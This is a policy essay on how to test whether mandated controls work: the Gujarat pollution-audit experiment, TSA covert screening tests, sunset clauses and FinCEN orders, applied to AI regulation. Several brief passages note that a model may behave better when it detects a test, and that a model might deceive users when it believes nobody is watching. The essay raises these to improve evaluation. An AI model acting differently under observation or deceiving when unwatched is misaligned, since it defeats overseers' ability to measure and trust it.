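Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in many other industries do. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor.

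Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

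The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some were probably making up numbers. The regulator gave the reports little attention because it didn't trust them. Industry went to court to have the requirement abolished and lost. For more than a decade, plants kept buying audits that few people believed because the law required them.

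Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of those plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the engineers'.

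| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Plants that submitted an audit in the second year | 64% | 70% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

The difference in submissions was not statistically significant, so a regulator who looked only at the compliance rate would have missed the reform's effect. The same was true in the first year, when slightly fewer plants in the reformed group submitted audits.

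Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. Pollution at plants in the reformed system also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

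The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, for example, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

AI developers also often choose who tests their models and control what the testers can see. A legislature could copy Gujarat by charging developers a fee, paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them without the developer's involvement. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Surprise tests would also help, because Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

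Other parts of the experiment would be harder to transfer. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one was careless or dishonest, whereas two red teams may disagree because one is more skilled or had a better idea. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore require a way to know the right answer, such as planting faults for them to find.

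Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. The experiment involved more than 30 audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and a team that is good at testing for one may be poor at testing for the other. Developers would also have to share some of their most valuable secrets with auditors they did not choose.

The biggest difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so accurate audits gave owners a reason to clean up. A developer in California or New York that truthfully reports an alarming red-team result has violated, at most, a standard it set for itself. Honest audits could still lead to public pressure or lawsuits, but we can't tell from the Gujarat results whether those would be enough.

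Repeating some of the tests is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat audits to copy, provided that developers keep the tested version available. Half of the repeat measurements in Gujarat took place more than ten days after the auditor's visit. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was available for less time than that.

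## How to measure whether a control works

Gujarat's experiment measured both how truthfully auditors reported and how much the plants polluted. Most evaluations of mandated controls stop at the first kind of result. Efficacy concerns the second, and in terms of rates,

efficacy = 1 − (harm rate with the control ÷ harm rate without it).

Rates are better than counts because the activity a control covers often grows. Suppose a provider with one million accounts has 12 serious cases of misuse in a year. It introduces a check, and the next year it has 18 cases among two million accounts. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 12 to 9 per million accounts. If nothing else changed, the check's efficacy is 1 − 9/12, or 25%.

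Something besides the check nearly always changes between the first year and the second. The first year's rate is only an estimate of what the provider's rate would have been in the second year without the check, which can't be observed. In AI it may be a poor estimate, because customers may have been using a much weaker model in the first year. Rates at firms that ignore the mandate aren't a reliable substitute either, since a firm that skips a required check is probably careless in other ways.

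### Six methods, from weakest to strongest

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity counts | Reports filed, customers checked, money spent | The amount of work | Firms can do more work without preventing more harm |
| Use by the intended reader | Access logs and surveys | How often people consult a document | People may read it and change nothing |
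| Incident records | Known cases of harm | A count or rate of recorded harm | Better reporting looks like more harm |
| Seeded tests | Known bad cases that testers plant | The share that the control catches | Real cases may differ from the planted ones |
| Comparison over time or between places | Harm rates with and without the rule | An estimate of efficacy | Other things change, or the harm moves |
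| Staggered or randomised introduction | Harm rates in groups that start at different times | A better estimate of efficacy | There may be too few firms or incidents |

Airport security illustrates the problem with activity counts. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, defends its record by citing the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year. That count doesn't show what share of prohibited items the officers find. If they found 1,000 knives, that would be about 95% of the total if passengers had carried 1,050, but only 10% if they had carried 10,000. The count also doesn't show how many of the passengers caught with prohibited items meant any harm.

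Spending is no better as a measure. Roth (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, testified in *TSA* that covert tests in 2014 found checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million. The TSA had also spent about $878 million over six years on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception, but could not show that the programme was cost-effective.

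Access logs, like those for currency transaction reports, at least show which documents nobody opens. They would be more informative if readers also recorded, at the time, any decision that a document changed.

Incident records measure harm more directly, but a reporting duty can distort them. If firms used to report 20 of 100 incidents and now report 60 of 80, the official count has tripled even though the actual number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

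A comparison over time can show a large drop that is hard to attribute to the control. The American government introduced universal screening of passengers and baggage in January 1973, and Rahmanan notes that hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. If screening caused the whole drop, its efficacy was 92%. But in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them, so the whole drop can't be attributed to screening.

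Comparing a place that has a control with one that doesn't helps account for changes that affect both, but the comparison can mislead if the control pushes cases from one place to the other. Suppose two neighbouring states each have 100 cases of a certain fraud a year. One introduces a control, and the next year it has 70 cases while its neighbour has 90. Measured against the state's own previous year, the control's efficacy is 30%. Measured against the neighbour, it is 1 − 70/90, or 22%. But if ten of the neighbour's cases were committed by fraudsters who had moved there to avoid the control, each state would have had 80 cases without it, and the total would still have been 160. The control moved ten cases and prevented none, so its efficacy across the two states is zero.

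Random assignment accounts for most of the other differences between groups. A regulator with 40 providers could draw lots so that 20 start a new check in January and 20 in July, then compare the two groups over the first half of the year. If the regulator lacks the staff to start everyone at once, some providers would have to wait even without the lottery.

Comparing a group that uses a check with one that doesn't may involve too few incidents to show whether the check works. Suppose each group would normally have 100 incidents in six months, and the check prevents a fifth of them in the group that uses it. The expected counts are 80 and 100. If incidents are independent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 13 (the square root of 180), so a gap of 20 could plausibly be due to chance. A check that prevented half of the incidents would be easy to detect, but one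 that took a year to have any effect would look useless in a six-month comparison.

The ranking applies when each method is done well. A careful seeded test can give better evidence than a comparison between two countries that differ in many other ways.

### The arithmetic of a seeded test

Suppose testers plant 200 bad cases and the control catches 150, or 75%. Another 200 cases would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), about 3.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 69% to 81%. If the control had caught 15 of 20 cases, the rate would also be 75%, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 53% to 89% (using the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples), too wide to distinguish a mediocre control from a good one.

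When a control catches every bad case in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate needs a different calculation. If the control misses a proportion p of bad cases, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a miss, the control could therefore still miss up to about 1% of bad cases, and after 30 trials, up to about 10%.

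These calculations apply only to the kinds of cases the testers planted. Suppose the 200 cases were applications for computing power, in four groups of 50: invented people, crude forgeries, names on an official list, and real companies that hid their owners. A provider that caught everyone in the first three groups and nobody in the fourth would score 75%. By the same rule of three, its catch rate for hidden owners is probably below 3/50, or 6%. A customer who knew this could apply through a company that hid its owner and would probably not be caught, despite the provider's overall score of 75%.

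Testers should also submit honest cases, to measure how often a control wrongly flags them. A provider that refuses every applicant catches all the bad ones, and when few customers are malicious, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

A control's catch rate can also differ from how much it reduces harm. Suppose 100 people would each do harm if a provider let them in. A check stops 75 of them, but 30 of those get what they need elsewhere, so 55 still do harm and the check's efficacy is 45%. Deterrence would raise that figure. If 40 of the 100 hear about the check and give up, 60 apply and the check stops 45. If the same proportion of those stopped succeed elsewhere, 18 do, and the check misses another 15, so 33 people do harm. Efficacy is then 67%, although the catch rate is still 75%.

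### Covert tests at American airports

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., 2015) reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, screeners were catching between about 1% and 12% of such items, so even a test this small was enough to rule out that the checkpoints worked well.

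The figures came from officials briefed on a secret report, and the government has not published its own figures. Fishel and colleagues wrote that the tests covered dozens of airports, but Roth, whose office ran them, later told Congress that they covered eight. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent at every airport.

Roth testified that the testers in 2015 were auditors without any special knowledge or training. If they had known exactly which weaknesses to exploit, the results would exaggerate how easily an ordinary attacker could get through. In 2013, John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had defended the agency against similar results by describing its testers as "super terrorists" who had that knowledge.

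A failed test at the checkpoint doesn't mean that an attack would have succeeded. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back. A hijacker with a smuggled knife now has to get past both. But a locked door doesn't stop a bomb, so the checkpoint matters much more for explosives than for knives. A single catch rate for both would hide this difference.

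The department quickly reassigned the TSA's acting administrator (Lore, 2015) and ordered changes to training and procedures. The retraining contributed to longer queues in early 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Between May 2015 and June 2019, the TSA identified 62 risks that might call for new training and changed its courses in response to 56 of them, HSToday reports. This shows that the agency responded to problems, but it is another count of activity and doesn't measure whether the training worked.

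The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017, this time at 20 airports. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats a source's claim that about 80% of attempts succeeded. The number of attempts and the items involved are secret, so the drop from 95% to 80% may reflect an easier test rather than better screening. The TSA agreed with all eight resulting recommendations. By June 2019 it had completed one, according to Bumgardner's *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations* (2019).

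The TSA also runs its own covert tests, which show that a large sample can still give the wrong answer. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017, enough to bring the sampling error on an overall catch rate below one percentage point. But local airport staff ran some of the tests and teams from headquarters ran others, using the same scenarios. At checkpoints, the local tests consistently produced higher catch rates, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable results.

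GAO staff watched 22 of these tests and saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, which could have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every locally run test GAO observed and failed many of those run by headquarters.

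The choice of test scenarios was a separate weakness. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for passengers the agency considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios in the following year's tests involved those lanes. The results therefore provided almost no evidence about that route, however well screeners did on the other 29.

Another TSA office had a better method. It chose airports at random and built every test item centrally. Because news of a test spreads quickly, it tested several checkpoints at once and then left. For one scenario it ran 280 tests, enough for a margin of error of at most about six percentage points if the tests were independent. But good measurement didn't guarantee repairs. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses the office had submitted since 2015 to the process meant to fix them.

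For years, the TSA sent the inflated local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. After GAO's report, it concluded that its local and headquarters tests were too unreliable to describe the country as a whole. In March 2020 it replaced them with Index Testing, which uses specially trained teams and standard test items. GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

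### Applying the methods to AI controls

Authorised testers of KYC checks could go further than *Global Shell Games* by submitting false documents to cloud providers and AI developers, with enough applications of each kind to report separate results. If the checks caught 30 of 40 applications from companies with hidden owners, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 60% to 86%. The testers would also submit honest applications, and they would cancel any application that succeeded before the provider handed over anything dangerous.

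Staff who expect an annual test may be careful only in the week of the test. The TSA can test airport X-ray operators at any time by projecting images of fictional guns and explosives onto X-rays of real luggage, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. A cloud provider could plant test applications among the files its reviewers handle every day. This would test the reviewers but not the earlier steps, just as a projected gun doesn't test the X-ray machine.

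A seeded test of model cards has to measure readers' decisions, because the cards don't catch anything themselves. Suppose researchers recruit 400 people who buy software for emergency services and ask each to choose between two transcription models. One has a lower average error rate but often fails with strong accents, which makes the other safer. Half of the buyers, chosen at random, receive model cards that give the error rates by accent, and the other half receive only the averages. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second choose the safer model, the cards have cut bad choices by a fifth. The 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from almost zero to about 20 points, so the researchers would want a larger sample.

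The researchers should also ask the buyers what the cards said. If most buyers understood the warning and chose the riskier model anyway, clearer writing won't help. The experiment may also overstate the cards' effect, because participants read what they are given. If only one buyer in ten opens a card in ordinary life, the ten-point improvement shrinks to about one point.

This experiment would miss any faults that developers fix because they know they will have to publish the results. To measure that effect, a regulator could impose the documentation duty on some developers before others and have independent testers compare the models the two groups release.

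A second, independent red team can estimate how many faults the first one missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults. The second team, which hasn't seen the first team's report, finds 15, of which 10 are on the first team's list. The first team therefore found two-thirds of the faults the second team found. If it found two-thirds of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

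The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults, which is likely when they use similar methods. If the teams specialise in different kinds of fault, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high. A developer can check for both problems by planting a few faults that neither team knows about and counting how many they find.

The second team should then attack the repaired version that customers use. If five of the 25 known faults can still be exploited, the repairs have removed 80% of them. This percentage is closer to a measure of efficacy than any statement that testing took place, but it counts trivial and catastrophic faults equally unless the evaluators report them separately.

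### Objections to measuring efficacy

Some harms are too rare for their counts to show whether a control works. A decade without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year, by the rule of three (95% confidence).

Evaluators can test the step where a control is supposed to block harm, such as by checking whether a tester posing as a customer can buy restricted chips or whether a model gives testers usable help with a weapon. If the control fails at that step, it can't be stopping catastrophes that way, although it may still deter people who don't know how weak it is. If it succeeds, attackers may still have another route, so passing the test doesn't prove that the control saves lives.

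Critics also worry, reasonably, that publishing results could help attackers, since a catch rate of 5% would invite people to try. But secrecy can keep results from the people who need them. In 2025, the United States began letting air passengers keep their shoes on at security checkpoints. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators who then tested checkpoints questioned whether the scanners could reliably detect threats hidden in footwear. The Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them leaders of the TSA, which would have to fix any problem. The inspector general issued the full report in November 2025, and four months later the TSA had still not sent the formal response that was due within 90 days.

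Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House hearing in November 2026 that the shoes-on policy had never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). Schneier thinks taking off shoes never made passengers safer. The public dispute has continued without the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

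Evaluators of AI controls could give the full results to the firm and its regulator immediately, then publish the overall catch rate after the firm has had time to make repairs and a second test has checked them. They could keep methods and specific weaknesses secret for longer. A fixed publication date would stop a firm from postponing publication by delaying repairs.

Another objection is that people will game any measure that affects their careers. In fiscal year 2018, the TSA began judging airport managers partly on the gap between local and headquarters test results. The gap generally narrowed, but at checkpoints it remained above the limit. Managers could have narrowed it by running local tests more honestly, which was the aim, or by warning screeners about headquarters tests. We can't tell from the gap alone which they did. Regulators can make gaming harder by using outside testers,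 changing the cases often and counting false alarms as well as misses. Some gaming will probably continue, so they should also compare the scores with evidence that the firm doesn't control, such as reports from victims.

The last objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI systems well enough. Models that recognise a test can behave better than they do in ordinary use, as screeners do when they recognise the test bag. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) also cites critics who think it may be impossible to measure compliance with the EU AI Act, because experts haven't agreed on benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability.

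Marino and Lane want software to check compliance continuously, since a system may have changed by the time human assessors finish. To find out whether such software works, they propose a seeded test, in which it checks a collection of AI systems that experts have already labelled compliant or non-compliant. They treat a wrong verdict of "compliant" as the more serious error, because it leaves a fault in place. They have not built the collection, and they warn that the labels will be hard to produce because compliance can be a matter of judgement. Two experts could label each system separately, and researchers could score the software only on the cases where the experts agree and report how many cases they left out. If the experts disagreed about half of the systems, researchers could score the software on only the other half, and the disagreement would suggest that the law itself is unclear.

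Even a perfect checker would measure compliance rather than whether a control works. Efficacy is easier to test for some controls than for others. Evaluators can test an identity check by seeing whether a provider accepts a forged passport, and a model card by seeing whether a buyer chooses the transcription model that fails with strong accents. It is much harder to tell whether a model would deceive its users when it believes nobody is watching. Regulators could begin with identity checks and model cards, since methods for testing them already exist, and treat a good red-team result as provisional until evaluators can tell whether the model recognised the test.

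## How rules can make controls expire or be re-tested

If a control fails a test, the law still requires it until somebody amends or repeals the requirement, and both firms and officials have reasons to leave it in place. When lawmakers write a rule, they can decide who has to act after a failed test and what happens to the control if nobody does.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
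| Review clause | Officials must evaluate the control by a set date | The control stays |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The control ends |
| Delegated power to update | An agency may change a number or method without a new law | The old number or method stays |
| Time-limited order | An agency imposes a duty for a short, renewable period | The control ends |
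| Conditional approval | A regulator accepts something now, and its maker must prove later that it works | The approval usually stays |
| Right to substitute | A firm may switch to another control after showing that it works as well | The old control stays |

Under a sunset clause, supporters of a useless control have to persuade somebody to keep it, whereas a review clause leaves opponents to argue for its removal. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that expiry can be automatic or depend on a vote in the legislature, so drafters have to specify which they mean.

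In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argued for laws that end on a fixed date, especially when lawmakers face a newly recognised risk. Lawmakers know least about the risk when they first legislate, and an expiry date forces them to decide again later. Kysar (2011) replied that sunset provisions, which set these expiry dates, tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Both may be right, because an expiry date gives lawmakers an occasion to review the evidence but doesn't produce any.

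### Expiry laws in Texas and Australia

In the 1970s and early 1980s, 36 American states passed broad sunset laws. Many were disappointed with the results, and by 1992 only 22 still used theirs. Texas has kept its law since 1977. A commission there reviews a state agency's work before a set date, and the agency closes on that date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. Lawmakers abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews, and merged or transferred the work of another 54. In 2025, for example, they let the Texas Lottery Commission end but moved the lottery to another department. Lawmakers have also exempted many bodies from expiry. According to the Sunset Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in 2024 and 2025 were not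 subject to abolition.

Smaller requirements proved easier to remove than agencies. In two earlier legislative sessions, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and people, including guard dog trainers. These are more like mandated controls than agencies are, but the commission doesn't report whether anyone was harmed after the requirements ended.

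Under a 2003 Australian law, most individual federal regulations expire about ten years after registration. Before then, the responsible agency must review whether a regulation is still needed and fit for purpose, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Legislation Act 2003*. The agency then lets the regulation expire, remakes it or seeks a postponement.

By May 2017, 2,024 regulations and similar instruments had appeared on the official expiry lists. Ramesh (2018), in *Legislation Amendment (Sunsetting Review and Other Measures) Bill 2018*, reports that 60% of them had expired, been repealed or been replaced. That figure includes rules that an agency reissued in new words, so the share that ended for good could be anything up to 60%. Some of the other 40% may not have reached their expiry dates, because the lists include instruments due to expire up to 18 months later.

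Remaking a rule at least gives outsiders a chance to object. For example, Catholic Health Australia (2026) commented on a government plan to remake seven health insurance instruments that would otherwise expire in 2027.

Australia exempted some of its most important rules from automatic expiry. In *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, Stephen Argument, a former adviser to the Australian Senate committee that scrutinises regulations, describes how a schedule of exemptions grew from six classes of instrument to 58. In 2016, the government exempted all of the Migration Regulations, which would have expired in 2018. It promised to review them every ten years instead, but had no duty to publish the result or change anything.

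The immigration minister argued that remaking the regulations would be expensive and would leave millions of visa holders uncertain about their position. He also said that regular amendments already kept the regulations up to date. Argument replied that up-to-date regulations should be cheap to remake. This is a fair answer on cost, but it doesn't address the effect on visa holders, and a rule that millions of people rely on is hard to let lapse, whatever its merits.

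### Expiring forms and energy rules

In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before requesting information from the public, and the approval lasts at most three years. This expiry has a strong effect because, as FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes, nobody has to answer an information request that lacks a valid approval number.

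Even so, the currency transaction report has survived these renewals. The agency that wants a form also makes most of the case that it is useful, and the budget office has little independent evidence to challenge that case. In 2005, GAO found that officials often certified that forms met the Act's standards without adequate support. The time Americans spend on federal paperwork rose from about 7 billion hours in 1995 to nearly 10 billion in 2015. New programmes and a larger population explain some of the increase, which might have been larger without the Act.

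In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told US energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many existing energy rules, generally one year ahead. An agency can extend a rule by up to five years at a time after asking the public about the rule's costs and benefits. The order doesn't require the agency to measure whether the rule works, and an agency with too few staff could lose a good rule by missing the date. Adding an expiry date also amends the rule, so agencies may have to justify the change in court, as an agency had to when it tried to rescind the airbag rule.

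### Cash reports at the Mexican border

A 1988 US law lets the Treasury impose extra reporting duties on businesses in a chosen area if it finds "reasonable grounds". Each order lapses after at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it.

In March 2025, FinCEN used this power against Mexican drug cartels. It ordered money services businesses, such as shops that change currency or wire money, to file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $200 instead of $10,000. The order covered 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas.

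Several businesses sued. One in Texas expected its reports to rise from 10 a month to 3,288. FinCEN estimates that such filers need about 24 minutes per report, so the reports would take roughly 1,300 hours a month, enough work for eight full-time employees. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) describes a San Diego shop that had to comply for only one week. It lost more than half of the customers to whom the owner explained the rule, and a competitor five minutes' drive away was outside the area the order covered. The order may therefore have moved transactions out of the area as well as exposing them.

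In May 2025, federal courts in both states blocked enforcement against some of the businesses. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found no evidence of how many of the shops' transactions were criminal. FinCEN had chosen areas that already produced many reports, but offered no evidence that those areas produced more prosecutions.

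FinCEN has issued three further orders since then.

| In force from | Threshold | Area | Recent court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas | A trial court had exempted ten Texas businesses three days earlier |
| September 2025 | $1,000 | The same California ZIP codes, five whole Texas counties and two Arizona counties | Trial courts had blocked the first order for some businesses |
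| March 2026 | $1,000 | Two more Arizona counties and three in New Mexico added | No appeals court had ruled |
| September 2026 | $1,000 | California and Arizona dropped | An appeals court had ruled against the first order in July |

FinCEN (2025) said it raised the threshold to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, but it did not publish how many reports had been useful or how many cases began with a report. It gave no such evidence when it added counties in March 2026 either.

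FinCEN gave no reason for dropping California and Arizona in September 2026, but it was probably responding to the July ruling by the Ninth Circuit appeals court. That court covers California and Arizona but not Texas or New Mexico, and the reports are unlikely to have stopped being useful only in the states it covers. Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) draws the same connection, although the institute represented the San Diego shop and had an interest in claiming a victory.

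Morrison Foerster also says that coverage in Texas and New Mexico narrowed from whole counties to specific ZIP codes. That change may be small, because the latest order lists more than 100 ZIP codes for El Paso County alone, compared with six in the first order.

On 7 December 2026, the appeals court that covers Texas upheld the block there. Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026) reports that the judges found FinCEN's internal memo cited only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border. The current order runs until 1 March 2027.

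Each time an order expired, FinCEN had a chance to examine the results, but the law required only another finding of "reasonable grounds", and FinCEN repeated that finding in almost the same words. The lawsuits changed the orders more than the expiries did, even though the judges were deciding whether FinCEN had followed the law rather than whether the reports reduced crime.

FinCEN also missed a chance to learn from its orders. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that badly designed experimental rules make it unclear what caused a result. In September 2025, FinCEN changed the threshold, the area and the filing deadline all at once. It could have randomly assigned thresholds to areas and counted the investigations that followed.

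### Approval now, proof later

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, on the condition that the maker then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. A seeded test of an identity check provides similar early evidence, because it shows that the check does something promising but not that it reduces harm.

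In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer approvals that were more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had ended, and seven were still pending. At least nine therefore gained regular approval without trials showing either benefit.

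Withdrawing approval after a bad result can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker contested withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and simplifies withdrawal. An AI regulator could copy both changes by approving a new control only once a study of its effect has begun, and by setting the withdrawal procedure in advance.

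A right to substitute instead lets a firm supply the proof that a different control is as safe as the required one. American workplace safety law already lets an employer ask to use a different method if it shows that workers will be as safe as under the standard. In the earlier example of a $2 million control and a safer $1 million alternative, a firm could spend $300,000 on the necessary tests and recover the money in about four months. But the firm can only make this comparison if someone has tested the original control too.

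### What AI laws already provide

AI laws include several ways to make controls expire or be re-tested, but the main ones leave existing duties in force by default. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act stays as it is unless the Commission proposes amendments and the Parliament and member states approve them.

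Article 51 gives the Commission a faster way to update one threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that number itself as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This should help keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but only if the Commission uses the power. The American Treasury has been able to raise its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions for the past fifty years and has not done so.

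The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object, so its expiry date is a weak limit.

The Act also lets a provider that doesn't follow the Code of Practice show that it complies by other adequate means, so the Code doesn't impose one method on everybody. But the Act doesn't specify how to judge whether those means are adequate. The AI Office must encourage updates to the Code where appropriate, but the existing Code remains in place if it isn't updated.

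California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Only the legislature can adopt the changes. The review should help keep the law applying to the right developers, but it doesn't cover whether the duties on those developers reduce harm.

So far, governments have changed AI rules more often than these defaults would suggest. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Colorado delayed its AI law from February to June 2026. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department abandoned a worldwide system of export controls on AI chips two days before companies had to comply. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI testing.

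For now, instability may be at least as serious a problem as lock-in. Firms can't sensibly invest in a control that may be dropped before it starts, and researchers can't measure the effect of one that was never used. But these rules were all new, and few vendors, auditors or officials depended on them, as with the American register of company owners. Rules could be easy to remove in their first years and hard to remove later. In both periods, governments would be deciding without evidence of what the control does.

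### A model clause

A better clause would tie the default to a test result. Such a clause could have five steps for an identity check on customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

1. Harm and metric: the law states that the check exists to stop people from obtaining computing power for specified harmful uses. The regulator measures the share of planted bad applications that the check catches, separately for each kind, and the share of honest ones it wrongly refuses.
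2. Tester: the regulator chooses the tester, pays it from a levy on all providers and gives the provider no warning.
3. Interval: testing takes place at least once a year, and also within 60 days after a provider changes its check or starts serving a model with specified new abilities.
4. Pass level: for each kind of bad application, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 80%. For honest applications, the upper end of the interval for wrongful refusals must be no more than 5%.
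5. Failure: the provider has 90 days to repair the check, under temporary limits that protect the public. If it fails again, the regulator must replace the part that failed or let that part expire.

Suppose the tester plants the 200 applications from the earlier example, and the provider catches 150. The overall catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. If a law required a rate of at least 70%, the provider would pass if the law used the 75% figure and fail if it used the lower end of the interval. In either case, the provider would not learn from the result what to repair.

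The model clause gives a more useful result. With 50 applications of each kind, the provider must catch at least 46 to pass on that kind. It caught everyone who used a cruder method, such as a forged passport, so it passes on those kinds, but it fails on companies that hid their owners because it caught none of them. If it wrongly refused none of 100 honest applicants, it passes the test for wrongful refusals.

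Letting the whole check expire would be a mistake here. Suppose 100 malicious customers apply in a year, 40 hiding behind companies and 60 using the cruder methods. The current check stops the 60. If it expired, all 100 would get in. If the provider instead strengthened its ownership check enough to catch half of the hidden owners, it would stop 80.

If malicious customers learn about the gap and 90 of the 100 start hiding behind companies, the ownership check will stop only 10. The regulator should then replace it quickly, perhaps by requiring proof from a bank or an independent register.

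During the 90 days, the provider could allow only a small number of chips to any company whose ownership it can't confirm. This would also affect honest customers with complicated ownership, which gives the provider a reason to finish the repair. But a temporary limit can become permanent in the same way as the control it replaced, so it should end after a year unless the regulator shows through testing that it works.

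Expiry makes more sense when a control fails on every kind of case, no other control depends on it, and mistakes are easy to correct. A required document that expert readers never use and that never leads a developer to fix a fault would be a good candidate for expiry. If a control meant to prevent a catastrophe fails, it should normally be strengthened or replaced, because a gap in protection could cause serious harm.

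Regulators need a separate rule for inconclusive tests. Suppose a control costs $2 million a year, and there is a 10% chance that it prevents $100 million of harm a year. Its expected benefit is $10 million a year, so the regulator should keep it for now. But the same calculation would justify keeping it indefinitely if nobody learned anything more. The law should therefore require the regulator, after two inconclusive results, to fund a better test and explain publicly why the control remains in force.

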